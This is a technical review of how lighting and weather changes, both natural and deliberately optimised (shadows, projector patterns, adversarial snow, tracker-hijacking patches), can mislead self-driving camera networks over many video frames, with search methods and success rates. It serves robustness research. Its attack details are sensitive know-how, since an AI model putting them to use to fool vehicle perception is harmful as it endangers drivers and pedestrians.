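# Lighting and weather changes that mislead driving cameras over many video frames

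## How a driving system reads video, and what can disturb it

Camera-based driving systems rely partly or wholly on video to steer, accelerate and brake a vehicle. Neural networks locate other vehicles, identify road signs and trace the lane in each image, or frame. Changes in light and weather can make those networks err, for example when a shadow falls across a sign, a lamp throws a pattern onto the road, or rain streaks the view or settles on the windscreen. Cameras deliver many frames a second, so a mistake in one frame is often harmless because the next frame corrects it. Disturbances that last for many frames are more worrying because they can keep the network wrong long enough for the car to act on the mistake.

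### From the camera to the brakes

For most of the field's history, engineers built driving systems as a chain of separate modules. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on self-driving perception, divides the chain into perception, planning and control. Perception begins with detection, in which a network draws boxes around the objects in a frame. Classification gives each box a label, such as "pedestrian" or "stop sign", and a confidence score. Tracking then links the boxes across frames. If a box labelled "car" appears in one frame and a similar box appears slightly further left in the next, the tracker treats them as one car and updates the car's track, a record of its position and speed.

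The remaining steps work from the tracks. Prediction extends them into the future, by several seconds according to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026). Planning chooses a path that avoids the predicted positions, and control converts the path into commands for steering, throttle and brakes.

Each module relies on the output of the one before, so an error in perception can cascade into sudden braking or a collision, as Khan and colleagues point out. But Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* that an error in a single frame may never get that far. For example, if the detector misses a pedestrian in one frame, the tracker usually keeps the track alive through the short gap, and the miss doesn't reach the planner. If the detector keeps missing the same pedestrian, the track lapses, the predictor stops forecasting the pedestrian's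 movement, and the planner plans as if the pedestrian were not there.

Newer systems merge these steps into an end-to-end model, which is trained as a whole to map sensor input to a driving action or planned path. Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, released in 2024, replaced the company's hand-written driving rules with one neural network running from camera input to vehicle controls, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, stress that many current designs still keep learned intermediate stages. UniAD, an influential research model, keeps detection, tracking, mapping and prediction but trains them to serve the final plan.

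It is hard to tell from the architecture alone whether merging makes lasting errors less harmful. Ju and colleagues argue that end-to-end systems still depend on a consistent view of surrounding traffic over time. This seems right, because a model that uses several seconds of history can compensate for one bad frame, but it will also take in several seconds of consistently bad ones. Merging does mean that nobody can read off a rule for how many bad frames it takes to mislead the system. Other sensors may also help. Waymo's robotaxis combine cameras with radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), while Tesla's rely on cameras alone.

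### Noise in a file, changes in the scene

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a model's input that someone has chosen, by search or optimisation, so that the model errs. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, write the basic search as a minimisation. Given an image x and a classifier f, find the change δ that minimises

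λ‖δ‖ + J(f(x + δ), y\*)

The term ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, the loss J measures how far the classifier's output is from y\*, the wrong answer the attacker wants, and λ sets the balance between the two. This attack is targeted, whereas an untargeted attack accepts any wrong answer. A white-box attacker has access to the model's internals and can calculate which way to change each pixel, while a black-box attacker has only the model's outputs and must search by trial and error.

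When the search is run on an image file, it tends to produce faint noise across the whole picture, including the background. Eykholt and colleagues give four reasons why this noise rarely works in the physical world. A camera sensor may not register such a small change, and printers reproduce colours imperfectly. An attacker can alter a sign but not the trees behind it, and distance, angle and light all vary as the car approaches. They therefore confined the change to the sign's surface and optimised it over many views at once. Their black and white stickers made a classifier misread a stop sign in 84.8% of the frames they filmed from a moving car. Adding pixel noise directly to the video requires a different kind of access. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes one way to do this, which is to intercept the camera's data before the operating system processes it. An attacker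 with that much access to the car has little need to mislead the camera with shadows.

### Two meanings of "physically realisable"

A perturbation is physically realisable if it can occur in the scene in front of the camera. Researchers use the phrase to make two rather different claims.

A person can produce misleading lighting changes. In the road test in *SLAP* (2020), a projector about two metres from a real stop sign cast a computed pattern onto it while a car approached at 10–15 km/h. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes a method that uses sunlight instead of a lamp. Shaped screens on private land let sunlight through their gaps, leaving bright strips on the road that resemble lane markings.

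The other claim is that nature can produce such a disturbance. Optimised attacks fit this claim poorly, because nobody can choose where raindrops fall. Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn (2023), in *Distracting Downpour*, used simulated snow, rain, sparks and fog to attack optical flow, an estimate of how each pixel moves between two frames. They scattered particles at random through a three-dimensional scene, then used an optimiser to shift each particle and adjust its colour and transparency until the flow estimate went wrong. A shorter earlier paper, *Attacking Motion Estimation with Adversarial Snow* (2022), used 3,000 flakes and describes the result as "indistinguishable from ordinary snow".

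That describes how the snow looks but leaves open how often such snow would fall. Real flakes aren't arranged to mislead a network, so optimised weather is best read as a worst case that real weather might approach. How closely depends on how many arrangements of flakes cause large errors. If only a tiny fraction do, the result matters little on the road, but if random snow already causes much of the error, ordinary winter weather is enough to cause problems. It is therefore useful to test both optimised and random snow. Schmalfuss and colleagues did this and found that large numbers of small, bright, randomly placed particles already changed the flow estimates considerably.

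### What a pixel records

A simple model covers most of light's effects on an image. A pixel's brightness is the reflectance of the surface (the share of light it sends back) times the light falling on it. *ShadingNet* (2019) writes this as I = ρs, where ρ is reflectance and s is shading, which depends on the strength and colour of the light and the angle at which it strikes. *MotionPatch* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses the same multiplication when inserting artificial pedestrians into reconstructed driving scenes. It multiplies each point's surface colour by the estimated scene lighting, then adds the surface colour times the light from nearby lamps.

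Added light can therefore only brighten a surface, and it brightens pale surfaces most. For example, white paint might have a reflectance of 0.8 and dark paint 0.1. Under one unit of ambient light (the light already on the scene), a lamp that adds half a unit raises the white paint's brightness from 0.8 to 1.2, but the dark paint's only from 0.10 to 0.15. Under ten units of ambient light, the same lamp brightens either surface by just 5%. This is why projector experiments favour dim conditions. The *SLAP* road test took place shortly before sunset, at about 120 lux on the sign.

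Shade instead reduces s, though not to zero, because the open sky still lights a surface that the sun cannot reach. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows can be Dangerous*, measured the effect on 400 photographs, using a colour scale that separates lightness from hue. Lightness in the shadowed areas averaged 0.43 times its value outside them, while the two colour channels averaged 0.99 and 0.90 times theirs. A researcher can therefore imitate a shadow on a sign by multiplying the lightness inside a polygon by a single number. This method reproduces the main change, but it is crude. Real shadows have soft edges, and *ShadingNet* treats shadows separately because the plain shading term assumes unblocked light.

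Particles in the air alter the light on its way from the surface to the camera. For even fog, *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) uses the standard equation

I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = e^(−βd)

Here J is the clear image, t is the share of its light that gets through, A is the glow of light scattered by the fog, d is the distance to the object and β is the density of the fog. Visibility is the distance at which t falls to 5%, roughly 3/β. With visibility of 100 metres, 55% of the light from an object 20 metres away gets through, 22% from one at 50 metres and 9% from one at 80. The rest of the pixel is grey glow. The model treats A as constant over the whole image. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) notes that this is generally valid only by day, so the equation describes fog under street lamps and headlights poorly.

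Snowflakes and raindrops are large enough to affect the image individually. Schmalfuss and colleagues model some particles as adding their own brightness to a pixel, as a spark or a brightly lit flake would, and others as replacing the part of the background they cover. Water does more harm on the lens than in the air. A single drop on the lens can block or distort the picture badly enough to make the camera unusable, according to the survey *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021).

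### What the disturbance moves with

How a disturbance behaves over time depends mostly on what it is attached to, which may be the scene, the camera, or neither.

As a car approaches a sign, the sign drifts outward from the centre of the image and grows in inverse proportion to its distance, so it is four times as wide at 10 metres as at 40. A shadow on the sign, or a pattern from a fixed projector, is part of the scene, so it drifts and grows with the sign and covers the same part of it throughout. This helps an attacker because one well-chosen shape stays on its target for the whole approach, but the shape has to work at every size and angle along the way.

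A raindrop on the windscreen stays in the same place in the camera's image while the scene moves behind it. In *Raindrops on Windshield*, Soboleva and Shipitko (2021) found drops so steady that they outlined them by hand in only every 50th to 100th frame and copied the outlines onto the frames between. Such a drop covers each parked car only briefly as the camera passes. It can hide an object for long only if the object also stays in the same place in the image, as a vehicle ahead does when it travels in the same lane at the same speed. Distant objects also barely move in the image when the car drives straight, and Soboleva and Shipitko report that this caused an older detection method, which looked for unchanging regions, to mistake distant objects for drops.

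Falling snow belongs to neither, because each flake has its own motion in addition to the car's. Schmalfuss and colleagues therefore move every particle in three dimensions and then project it into each frame, so that near flakes travel further across the image than far ones and disappear behind solid objects. A near flake may cross the view in a few frames, so an error can last for seconds only if it persists as new flakes replace old ones. Fog has no visible particles to track, and its effect depends on distance. In the example above, the transmission of light from a sign rises from 9% to 55% as the car closes from 80 metres to 20, while the transmission from a vehicle that stays 50 metres ahead remains at 22% for as long as the fog lasts.

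At least one disturbance does not fit neatly into this sorting. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) studied small scratches on a lens or its cover. A scratch is fixed to the camera and usually harmless, but when a bright, compact light strikes it, a streak appears in the image and follows the light. If the light is another car's headlamp, the streak moves with that car from frame to frame. Flickering lamps add a different complication because many cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes the image line by line, so a lamp can change between one line and the next.

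### Coherence and persistence

A perturbation is temporally coherent if it changes from frame to frame as a real shadow, light or raindrop would. Persistent error means that the model's output is wrong over many consecutive frames. The two are easy to confuse, but neither implies the other.

Zhong and colleagues simulated a piece of cardboard fixed in front of a German 30 km/h sign, rendering one image per second from 8:25 to 8:35 in the morning. As the sun moves, the cardboard's shadow moves predictably across the sign for the whole ten minutes. The classifier reads the sign correctly until 8:28:07, then as 80 until 8:30:06 and as 20 until 8:30:52, when its answers become correct again. The error is persistent, lasting nearly three minutes, and for the first two it is also stable, meaning that the wrong answer stays the same.

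An attacker with access to the video stream could compute new pixel noise for each frame and cause errors for as long as they like, even though the noise changes from frame to frame in a way that no light or weather could. The pattern in *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences* (2025) is identical in every frame, but it still does not move with the scene.

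Coherence also comes in degrees. In *Attention-Aware Temporal Adversarial Shadows on Traffic Sign Sequences*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) lay a shadow of fixed shape and darkness over 30 frames of an approach and enlarge it step by step. But they had already cropped every frame to the sign and resized it, so a shadow lying on the sign would take up a constant share of the picture. Their growing shadow changes smoothly and looks plausible, but it does not quite match how a shadow cast by the sun would behave.

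MohajerAnsari and colleagues count errors in a more useful way. Instead of a per-frame success rate, they report a sequence-level success rate, which is the share of clips in which at least a set number of frames are wrong. The per-frame rate is the share of frames in which the model errs under the perturbation, so 50% could mean that half the clips are wrong from start to finish or that every clip is wrong in every second frame. A tracker would respond very differently to the two. Wang and colleagues make a similar complaint about attacks that use printed clothing, where a strong average can hide frames in which the detector still finds the pedestrian. However, the sequence-level rate does not require the wrong frames to be consecutive. A 30-frame clip with every second frame wrong meets a threshold of 15, even though a tracker may well bridge every gap.

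## How many frames in a row must be wrong

Engineers set in advance how long a tracker will keep following an object after the detector stops detecting it. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, used this limit to work out how reliable an attack on a driving system would have to be. Their experiments are now old for this field, but later papers still use their numbers, usually without stating the experimental conditions.

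### Creating and deleting a track

The common design, known as tracking by detection, repeats the same steps in every frame:

1. The tracker predicts where each known object should now be, using its last position and velocity. Most trackers do this with a Kalman filter, a method that blends a prediction with a new measurement and weights each by how noisy it is likely to be.
2. It compares the predicted boxes with the detector's boxes and pairs those that overlap best.
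3. It updates the position and velocity of every track that has found a partner.
4. A box that matches no track starts a count. If the detector finds the object in H consecutive frames, the tracker creates a track for it.
5. A track that matches no box carries on along its predicted path. After R consecutive frames without a match, the tracker deletes it.

H keeps brief false detections out of the record, and R keeps real objects in it when the detector briefly misses them. Jia and colleagues cite a recommendation to set H at 0.2 times the frame rate and R at twice the frame rate, which gives H = 6 and R = 60 at 30 frames per second. They say deployed systems usually use smaller values, and they also tested H = 2 and R = 5.

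At that frame rate, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 0.46 metres per frame, which is 28 metres in 60 frames and just over 2 metres in 5. A disturbance therefore has to last for most of the approach to a crossing before the tracker drops a pedestrian if R = 60, but only for about half a car's length if R = 5.

### Where the 98% figure comes from

Jia and colleagues argued that an attack which only erases an object from the detections must succeed on 60 frames in a row, and that this takes a success rate above 98% per frame. *ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) and *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025) both repeat this figure as a general requirement for attacks on detection.

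If an attack must make R = 60 frames in a row wrong, it can succeed in 59 of 60 frames (98.3%) and still fall short, because a single match restarts the count. The fraction depends on R, so for R = 5 it is 4 of 5 frames (80%). It doesn't give the probability of a full run.

Calculating the probability of a run of wrong frames requires an assumption about how errors in neighbouring frames are related. If each frame is wrong with probability p (the per-frame success rate), independently of the others, the chance that R particular frames are all wrong is p^R. For R = 60, this is about 30% at p = 0.98 and about 0.2% at p = 0.9. A longer exposure gives more opportunities for such a run, so over four seconds the chance of a 60-frame run somewhere in the sequence rises to about 65% at p = 0.98, but only to 1.3% at p = 0.9. If errors are independent, then, tracking looks like a very strong protection.

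The assumption that frames fail independently is a poor one for light and weather. Neighbouring frames are a thirtieth of a second apart, and a shadow on a sign looks almost identical in both, so a detector that fails on one will probably fail on the other. In the extreme case, where the errors are fully correlated, the detector is either right or wrong for a whole encounter, and a 90% error rate per frame means that it is wrong throughout nine encounters in ten.

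In a simple model, the chance of an error depends only on whether the previous frame was wrong, and runs of wrong frames last L frames on average. If a fraction p of all frames are wrong, the chance that a given 60-frame window is entirely wrong is p(1 − 1/L)^59.

| Share of frames wrong | Average length of a wrong spell | Chance that a given 60-frame window is all wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 50 frames (independent errors) | 30% |
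| 90% | 10 frames (independent errors) | 0.2% |
| 90% | 60 frames | 33% |
| 90% | 300 frames | 74% |
| 60% | 300 frames | 49% |
| 90% | the whole encounter | 90% |

A disturbance that fools the detector in only 60% of frames, but in spells averaging ten seconds, is more likely to hide an object for two seconds than one that fools it in 98% of frames at random. The average failure rate alone is therefore a poor measure of the danger. Errors during a real approach to a sign or a pedestrian should fall between these two patterns, because the changing distance and angle will reduce the correlation between frames.

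### Inventing an object, or keeping one from being tracked

Inventing an object is easier than deleting one because H is smaller than R. If each frame independently has a 90% chance of a false detection, the chance of six in a row is 53%. A pattern that produces a false box in half the frames has about a 37% chance of creating a track within two seconds, but its chance of erasing an object for 60 frames in a row is effectively zero. The tracker links false boxes only if they overlap from one frame to the next, which is more likely when the pattern stays fixed to the road or a wall.

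The 98% figure from Jia and colleagues applies to hiding vehicles that the tracker was already following. If a shadow already covers an object when it first comes into range, there is no track to delete, and the shadow only has to prevent H correct detections in a row. If the detector misses the object in half the frames, independently, the calculation used for false boxes, with correct detections in place of false ones, shows that the object stays untracked for the first two seconds about 63% of the time. The 60-frame requirement therefore applies to disturbances that begin after the tracker has picked the object up, such as a lamp that someone switches on as the car approaches. A shadow that already lies across a crossing can keep an object untracked with a much lower miss rate, provided that it also causes misses at long range.

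### Moving a track instead of deleting it

The main contribution of Jia and colleagues was tracker hijacking, an attack that does not need a long run of wrong frames. They computed a patch for the back of a vehicle that made the detector drop the true box and report a box of similar shape slightly to one side. The false box still overlapped enough to match the existing track, so the tracker treated the shift as movement and gave the track a sideways velocity. Once the attack stopped, the detector found the vehicle again, but by then the track had drifted too far away to match. The false track could continue for up to R frames, and the real vehicle had no track until the detector had found it H times in a row. With H = 6 and R = 60, the false track could last up to two seconds, and the real vehicle would have no track for a fifth of a second.

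The test used 20 clips, picked by hand from 100 random ones in the Berkeley Deep Drive dataset. In ten clips, the attack moved the track of a parked vehicle into the road, and in the other ten it moved the track of a vehicle ahead out of the road. The detector was YOLOv3, a popular fast model at the time. Hijacking needed two to three attacked frames on average and worked nearly every time with three. A single frame was enough in 30% to 50% of cases, depending on how much weight the Kalman filter gave new detections. Erasing the box succeeded in at most about 25% of cases until it had lasted for R frames.

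However, those three frames are all successes, and the count doesn't show how hard they are to achieve. Ma and colleagues ran the earlier method against combinations of four detectors and four trackers. Their own printed-patch attack had an average success rate of 98.1%, about four times that of the earlier method. They attribute the gap to how the older method handled its two aims of erasing one box and creating another. On a real vehicle outdoors, their attack's success rate averaged 77.5%. They also tested Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, in simulation.

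Hijacking requires a false box in a chosen place, so it's mainly something a person might do deliberately. Rain or a passing shadow could shift a box by accident, but would keep shifting it in the same direction only by coincidence. Wang, Man and colleagues describe an earlier attack, AttrackZone, that used a projector to steer a track in dark surroundings, though only against trackers that follow a single object.

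Newer trackers still have the underlying weakness. Wang, Man and colleagues moved a simulated pedestrian or car close to another one, along a path that made the tracker swap their identities, without tampering with the detector. This worked every time against SORT, a simple tracker of the kind described above, and up to 93% of the time against five more recent ones. Every detection was correct, so the errors came from the prediction and matching steps.

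Other trackers replace these steps with a learned memory of each object. In *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked five of them: MOTR, MOTRv2, MeMOTR, CO-MOT and Samba. The attacks lowered a standard tracking score by up to about 30 points and multiplied identity switches more than tenfold. Bouzidi and colleagues argue that a learned memory smooths out isolated bad frames but carries a corrupted state forward, whereas older trackers contain the damage because they match objects afresh in each frame. Their claim about older trackers fits poorly with hijacking, which works because an older tracker carries a false velocity forward. The attacks used pixel noise and simulated interference with the camera's hardware, so they don't directly show how shadows or snow would affect these trackers.

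### Comparing measures of success

The example below applies five measures, including the per-frame and sequence-level rates, to a classifier that reads a 30 km/h sign in two sequences of 12 frames each. The classifier is wrong in six frames of each sequence.

- Sequence A: 30, 80, 30, 20, 30, 80, 30, 20, 30, 80, 30, 20
- Sequence B: 30, 30, 30, 30, 30, 30, 80, 80, 80, 80, 80, 80

| Measure | Definition | A | B |
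|---|---|---|---|
| Per-frame success rate | Share of frames with a wrong answer | 50% | 50% |
| Sequence-level success rate | Share of clips with at least a set number of wrong frames (here six) | Counts as a success | Counts as a success |
| Longest run | Largest number of consecutive wrong frames | 1 | 6 |
| Share given one wrong class | Frames with the most common wrong answer, divided by all frames | 25% | 50% |
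| Entropy of the answers | −Σ q log₂ q over a time window, where q is the share of the window that each answer takes up (here the last four frames) | 1.5 bits | 0 bits |

If the car adopts a new speed limit after five identical readings in a row, which is the H rule applied to labels, it never changes its limit in sequence A but adopts 80 km/h at the eleventh frame of sequence B. If the wrong frames are instead missed detections of a vehicle and R is 5, the tracker keeps the track through sequence A and deletes it at the eleventh frame of sequence B.

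The longest run is the most useful of these for tracked objects because it can be compared directly with H and R. However, one correct frame in the middle of a long error cuts it in half. For a system that takes a majority vote over recent frames, one correct answer hardly matters, so the share of frames given one wrong class is a better measure. Entropy needs the most care to interpret. It is zero when every answer in the window is the same, even if every answer is right, so it describes an error only alongside an error rate. It is mainly useful for showing how easily a safety check for flickering answers could detect an error. Such a check could flag sequence A but not the last six frames of B.

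### Networks that take in several frames

Many newer detectors use past frames themselves, before any tracker runs. Often they combine the images from all the car's cameras into a bird's-eye view, a map of the surroundings from above. *OnlineBEV* (2025) distinguishes two ways of adding history to this map. A network can combine a fixed number of recent frames, so that a bad frame drops out after a set time. It can also keep a running memory and update it with every frame, where traces of a bad frame may linger.

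A detector that uses earlier frames can still be fooled, especially when those frames are also altered. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Temporal Feature Networks for Object Detection*, Pavlitskaya, Polley and colleagues (2022) attacked a network that takes in four frames and finds objects in the last. Noise on all four cut its average precision on cars from 74.8% to 2.1%. Noise on the last frame alone did much less damage, and the damage grew as they added noise to more of the preceding frames. In a separate test, a patch covering about 1% of the image cut average precision from 73.2% to 6.2%. The patch stayed in the same position in every image, as dirt on a lens would.

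Clean earlier frames therefore help a detector, and a lasting disturbance removes that help. In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect by keeping the current image the same and changing only the earlier frames. They inserted a traffic cone with altered colours into recorded scenes and ran BEVFormer, a bird's-eye-view detector that keeps a running memory of earlier frames. When the earlier frames showed an ordinary cone in the same spot, the detector missed the altered cone in 71% of the placements where it would have found a normal one. When the earlier frames also showed the altered cone, it missed 86%. Clean earlier frames roughly doubled the share of altered cones that the detector found, from 14% to 29%, but it still missed most of them.

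Other comparisons are harder to interpret because the networks differ in more than their use of past frames. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2023) attacked only the current frame of BEVDet4D, which adds one past frame to the detector BEVDet. BEVDet4D scored 15.9 out of 100 on a standard measure, against 10.7 for BEVDet. They attribute the difference to the clean past frame. But in *SABER*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that BEVDet4D also led by about five points on clean images, so the extra frame may have improved the detector generally without making it any harder to attack.

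Li and colleagues then tested a lasting disturbance by placing an optimised object beside vehicles in recorded scenes and keeping it fixed there from frame to frame. BEVDet missed 45% of the vehicles it had detected beside a plain grey cylinder. BEVDet4D, which uses one extra frame, missed 44%, so the extra frame made almost no difference when both frames contained the object. BEVFormer missed only 25%, but it also used a larger network and sharper images, so its memory may have had little to do with the result.

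Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations*, attribute BEVFormer's robustness to its memory of earlier frames. They attached patches to objects and kept each patch the same throughout a scene. Under the larger patches, BEVFormer's score fell from 47.9 to 29.0, while the score of DETR3D, a comparable detector without memory, fell from 42.2 to 23.2. BEVFormer still scored higher, but both lost about 19 points.

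A running memory could make things worse by accumulating errors. *RoboBEV* (2023), a benchmark of image corruptions, conjectures that this is why BEVFormer gained less from history than a network with a fixed window. Xie and colleagues tested the idea by attacking every frame. The larger version of BEVFormer did slightly worse with its memory than without, scoring 14.5 with it and 15.9 without. The smaller version did better with memory in three of the four types of attack, so the evidence for harm is fairly weak. The damage also seems to build up over a few frames and then level off. Xie and colleagues measured how far the attack pushed the network's internal map from its normal state, and this error rose from 0.11 in the first frame to 0.27 in the third, then stayed between 0.22 and 0.28 up to the eleventh. An attack on the eleventh frame alone produced an error of 0.16.

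Corruptions that are not optimised to fool a network show a similar pattern. The expanded benchmark, *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), covers artificially darkened, brightened, foggy and snowy images, among others. BEVFormer's internal error grew over consecutive corrupted frames but remained smaller than it was without past frames. Estimates of other vehicles' velocity suffered more, deteriorating markedly even under mild lighting changes, including in networks that use past frames. This matters for prediction because a wrong speed can mislead a planner even when the car's position is correct.

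These studies mostly report accuracy averaged over frames, not how long each error lasts. The tests by Cui and colleagues at several distances allow a rough estimate of that duration. BEVFormer's average confidence in the altered cone was 0.15 at 5 metres, 0.07 at 6.5 metres and 0.28 at 8 metres, all below their detection threshold of 0.3. At 10 metres it was 0.60, so the detector would usually have found the cone before losing it. A car at 50 km/h travels from 8 metres to 5 metres away in about six frames at 30 frames per second. Six missed frames are just enough to delete a track if R is 5, but only a tenth of the number needed if R is 60.

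## Shadows and changed daylight in recorded video

A shadow that makes a classifier misread a sign from 20 metres away may have no effect at 40, where the sign covers fewer pixels and appears at a different angle. A single shadow has to be effective along most of the approach to cause a long run of errors. Researchers usually look for such shadows on recorded images, where they can draw thousands of candidates and check which ones cause errors. Most of these researchers score images one at a time. The main exception is MohajerAnsari and colleagues, who fitted each shadow to a whole sequence of images.

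### One shadow for the whole approach

A short list of numbers, θ, describes the light, for example the corners of a triangular shadow and how dark it is. For each frame x_t, a renderer draws the light according to that frame's geometry g_t, meaning the position, size and angle of the sign. The search looks for the one θ that maximises the average error over all T frames:

θ\* = argmax_θ (1/T) Σ_t ℓ(f(render(x_t, θ, g_t)), y)

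Here f is the model, y is the right answer and ℓ is a loss that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker chooses θ once and the geometry determines how each frame changes, whereas pixel noise can be different in every frame.

A recording shows only one car's approach, and the next car will arrive with a different camera, speed and exposure. To handle this, Zhong and colleagues used expectation over transformation, a technique they credit to Athalye and colleagues. The search maximises the average error over randomly altered copies of the image, so that the result doesn't depend on one exact view. They shrank, tilted, blurred and brightened the copies at random, and varied the darkness of the shadow. Each candidate shadow's score was the average over ten altered copies and the original.

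The shadow that most reduces a classifier's average confidence in the right answer may not cause the longest run of errors. Suppose one shadow, over 30 frames, leaves that confidence at 0.9 in every fifth frame and cuts it to 0.01 in the rest. A second shadow cuts it to 0.3 in all 30 frames, and some wrong answer scores higher in each. The average confidence is 0.19 under the first shadow and 0.30 under the second, so a search that minimises the average will select the first. But the first shadow's longest run of errors is four frames, while the second keeps the classifier wrong for all 30.

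Adding altered copies doesn't solve this problem, because their scores are averaged too. A search could instead judge each candidate by its weakest frame or its longest run. *MotionPatch*, by Wang and colleagues, does something similar by adding a loss term that links consecutive views of the same pedestrian and rewards consistent success. But it optimises a pattern on clothing, and the shadow studies described here all use averages to guide their searches.

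Zhong and colleagues addressed another weakness, that the wrong answer may keep changing. They first searched for a shadow that caused any error, then for the shadow that made the classifier most confident in that same wrong answer. They cast the resulting shadow onto a US speed limit 25 sign in sunlight and filmed the sign while moving towards it. The classifier misread the sign in all 220 frames and read it as 35 in 95.9% of them, so a majority vote over recent frames would not have corrected the error. The result covers one approach to one sign, and the researchers marked the sign's position by hand in every frame, so no detector had to find it. In four indoor videos, with a flashlight in place of the sun, the classifier was wrong in 95% to 100% of frames, but the most common wrong answer made up only 71% to 93%.

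### Searching with and without gradients

An attacker with white-box access can calculate how the loss changes with each number in θ and adjust θ accordingly. This works only if every step from θ to the loss, including drawing the shadow, is smooth. Drawing a hard-edged shadow isn't smooth, because each pixel is either inside the shadow or outside it, so moving a corner slightly may change nothing or may suddenly darken a pixel.

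Zhong and colleagues assumed black-box access and first tried to estimate the gradients from the classifier's confidence scores. The estimates exploded or vanished, so they switched to particle swarm optimisation, which needs no gradients. This method moves a group of candidate triangles through the space of possible corner positions, drawing each towards the best position it has found and the best the group has found. Successful searches on a single image took an average of 91 tries for US signs and 127 for German ones. With a shadow of typical darkness, the search succeeded on 98.2% of the US images and 90.5% of the German ones. With a much fainter shadow, these rates fell to 72.7% and 66.7%.

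Estimated gradients worked better for patches of light. In *Natural Light Can Also be Dangerous*, Hsiao, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched for a round spot of light on a sign. They changed the spot's centre coordinates and radius slightly, one at a time, compared the classifier's outputs, and adjusted the spot to increase the loss. If the loss barely changed, they started again from a random position. This method did slightly worse than a particle swarm at first, but better as the number of tries grew. The two findings are compatible, since Hsiao and colleagues drew their spots with a neural network trained to imitate light on signs and adjusted only three numbers, whereas a triangle has six coordinates.

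With up to 400 tries per image, the spots of light fooled the classifiers on 72% to 87% of daytime images and 90% to 99% of night-time ones. Hsiao and colleagues also fooled a classifier on all four real signs they tested, using reflected sunlight by day and a flashlight at night. They used video only to train their light simulator and scored the attack on single images, so their success rates don't show how long an error would last. *Attention-Aware Temporal Adversarial Shadows on Traffic Sign Sequences*, by MohajerAnsari and colleagues, incorrectly describes their work as a test of lighting across video frames.

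Other studies of single signs have a similar limit. *RFLA* (2023) used reflected sunlight, and *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations* (Khan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared digital shadows, light patches and obstructions.

Either kind of search takes more computation on video, because testing one candidate on a 30-frame sequence requires 30 renderings and 30 runs of the model. Even if a sequence were no harder to attack than a single image, 127 tries would require about 3,800 runs.

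### A shadow fitted to 30 frames

MohajerAnsari and colleagues used the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which they describe as 1,306 sequences of 30 frames, each recorded as a car approached one sign. They trained a classifier on 85% of the sequences and kept the other 15%, about 196 sequences, for the attack. Without added shadows, the classifier correctly identified the sign in 97.3% of these test images.

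Each shadow was a triangle or quadrilateral that grew from frame to frame but kept the same shape and opacity. The renderer reduced the image's lightness inside the shadow and softened the shadow's edges.

A genetic algorithm chose the shadow's shape and opacity. It started with a set of random shadows, drew each one onto all 30 frames and calculated its average loss. It kept the better half, combined and randomly altered them to make new shadows, and repeated the process. The search ended once a shadow caused the classifier to make errors in the required number of frames.

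The loss had two parts. One depended on the classifier's confidence in the right answer. The other, an attention term, used a separate vision transformer, pretrained by a method called DINO, that maps the image regions it weights most heavily. This term rewarded shadows that changed the map. MohajerAnsari and colleagues ran the search with and without the attention term and counted the sequences in which the classifier got at least 29, 27 or 17 of the 30 frames wrong.

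| Wrong frames required | Triangle, without attention term | Triangle, with | Polygon, without | Polygon, with | Longest run must be at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 of 30 | 40.4% | 52.3% | 45.5% | 56.9% | 15 frames |
| 27 of 30 | 50.6% | 64.2% | 55.1% | 68.3% | 7 frames |
| 17 of 30 | 65.7% | 84.2% | 70.4% | 87.5% | 2 frames |

The last column is calculated from the frame counts, not taken from the paper. If 17 frames are wrong, the 13 correct ones can split them into as many as 14 groups, so the longest run could be only two frames. The highest success rate, 87.5%, could therefore reflect errors short enough for a tracker to bridge easily. The strictest threshold requires 29 wrong frames. A single correct frame can split these into runs of 14 and 15 at best, so the longest run is at least 15 frames, or half a second at 30 frames per second. The attack met this threshold in just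 over half of the sequences.

The runs may have been much longer than these minimums, but the paper doesn't report their lengths. It illustrates one sequence in which the wrong answer stayed the same, but gives no figures for how often this happened. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) shows how to report such runs. It tested patches in simulation on three driving systems built on vision-language models, which process images and text together. On motorways, the errors lasted an average of 6.9 to 7.8 consecutive frames, depending on the system.

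### Problems with the test

The growing shadow is the least realistic part of the design, because MohajerAnsari and colleagues had already cropped each frame to the sign. In their example settings, the shadow's width and height grow from 60% to 100% of their final values, which nearly triples its area. The sun doesn't move fast enough to cause that much growth during a drive past a sign.

The shadow's change in size could raise or lower the success rates. A smaller shadow in the early frames hides less of the sign, which should make errors less likely. But a shadow that covers most of the sign only at the end might be easier to fit than one that has to work at full size throughout. Repeating the search with a constant size would show which effect is larger.

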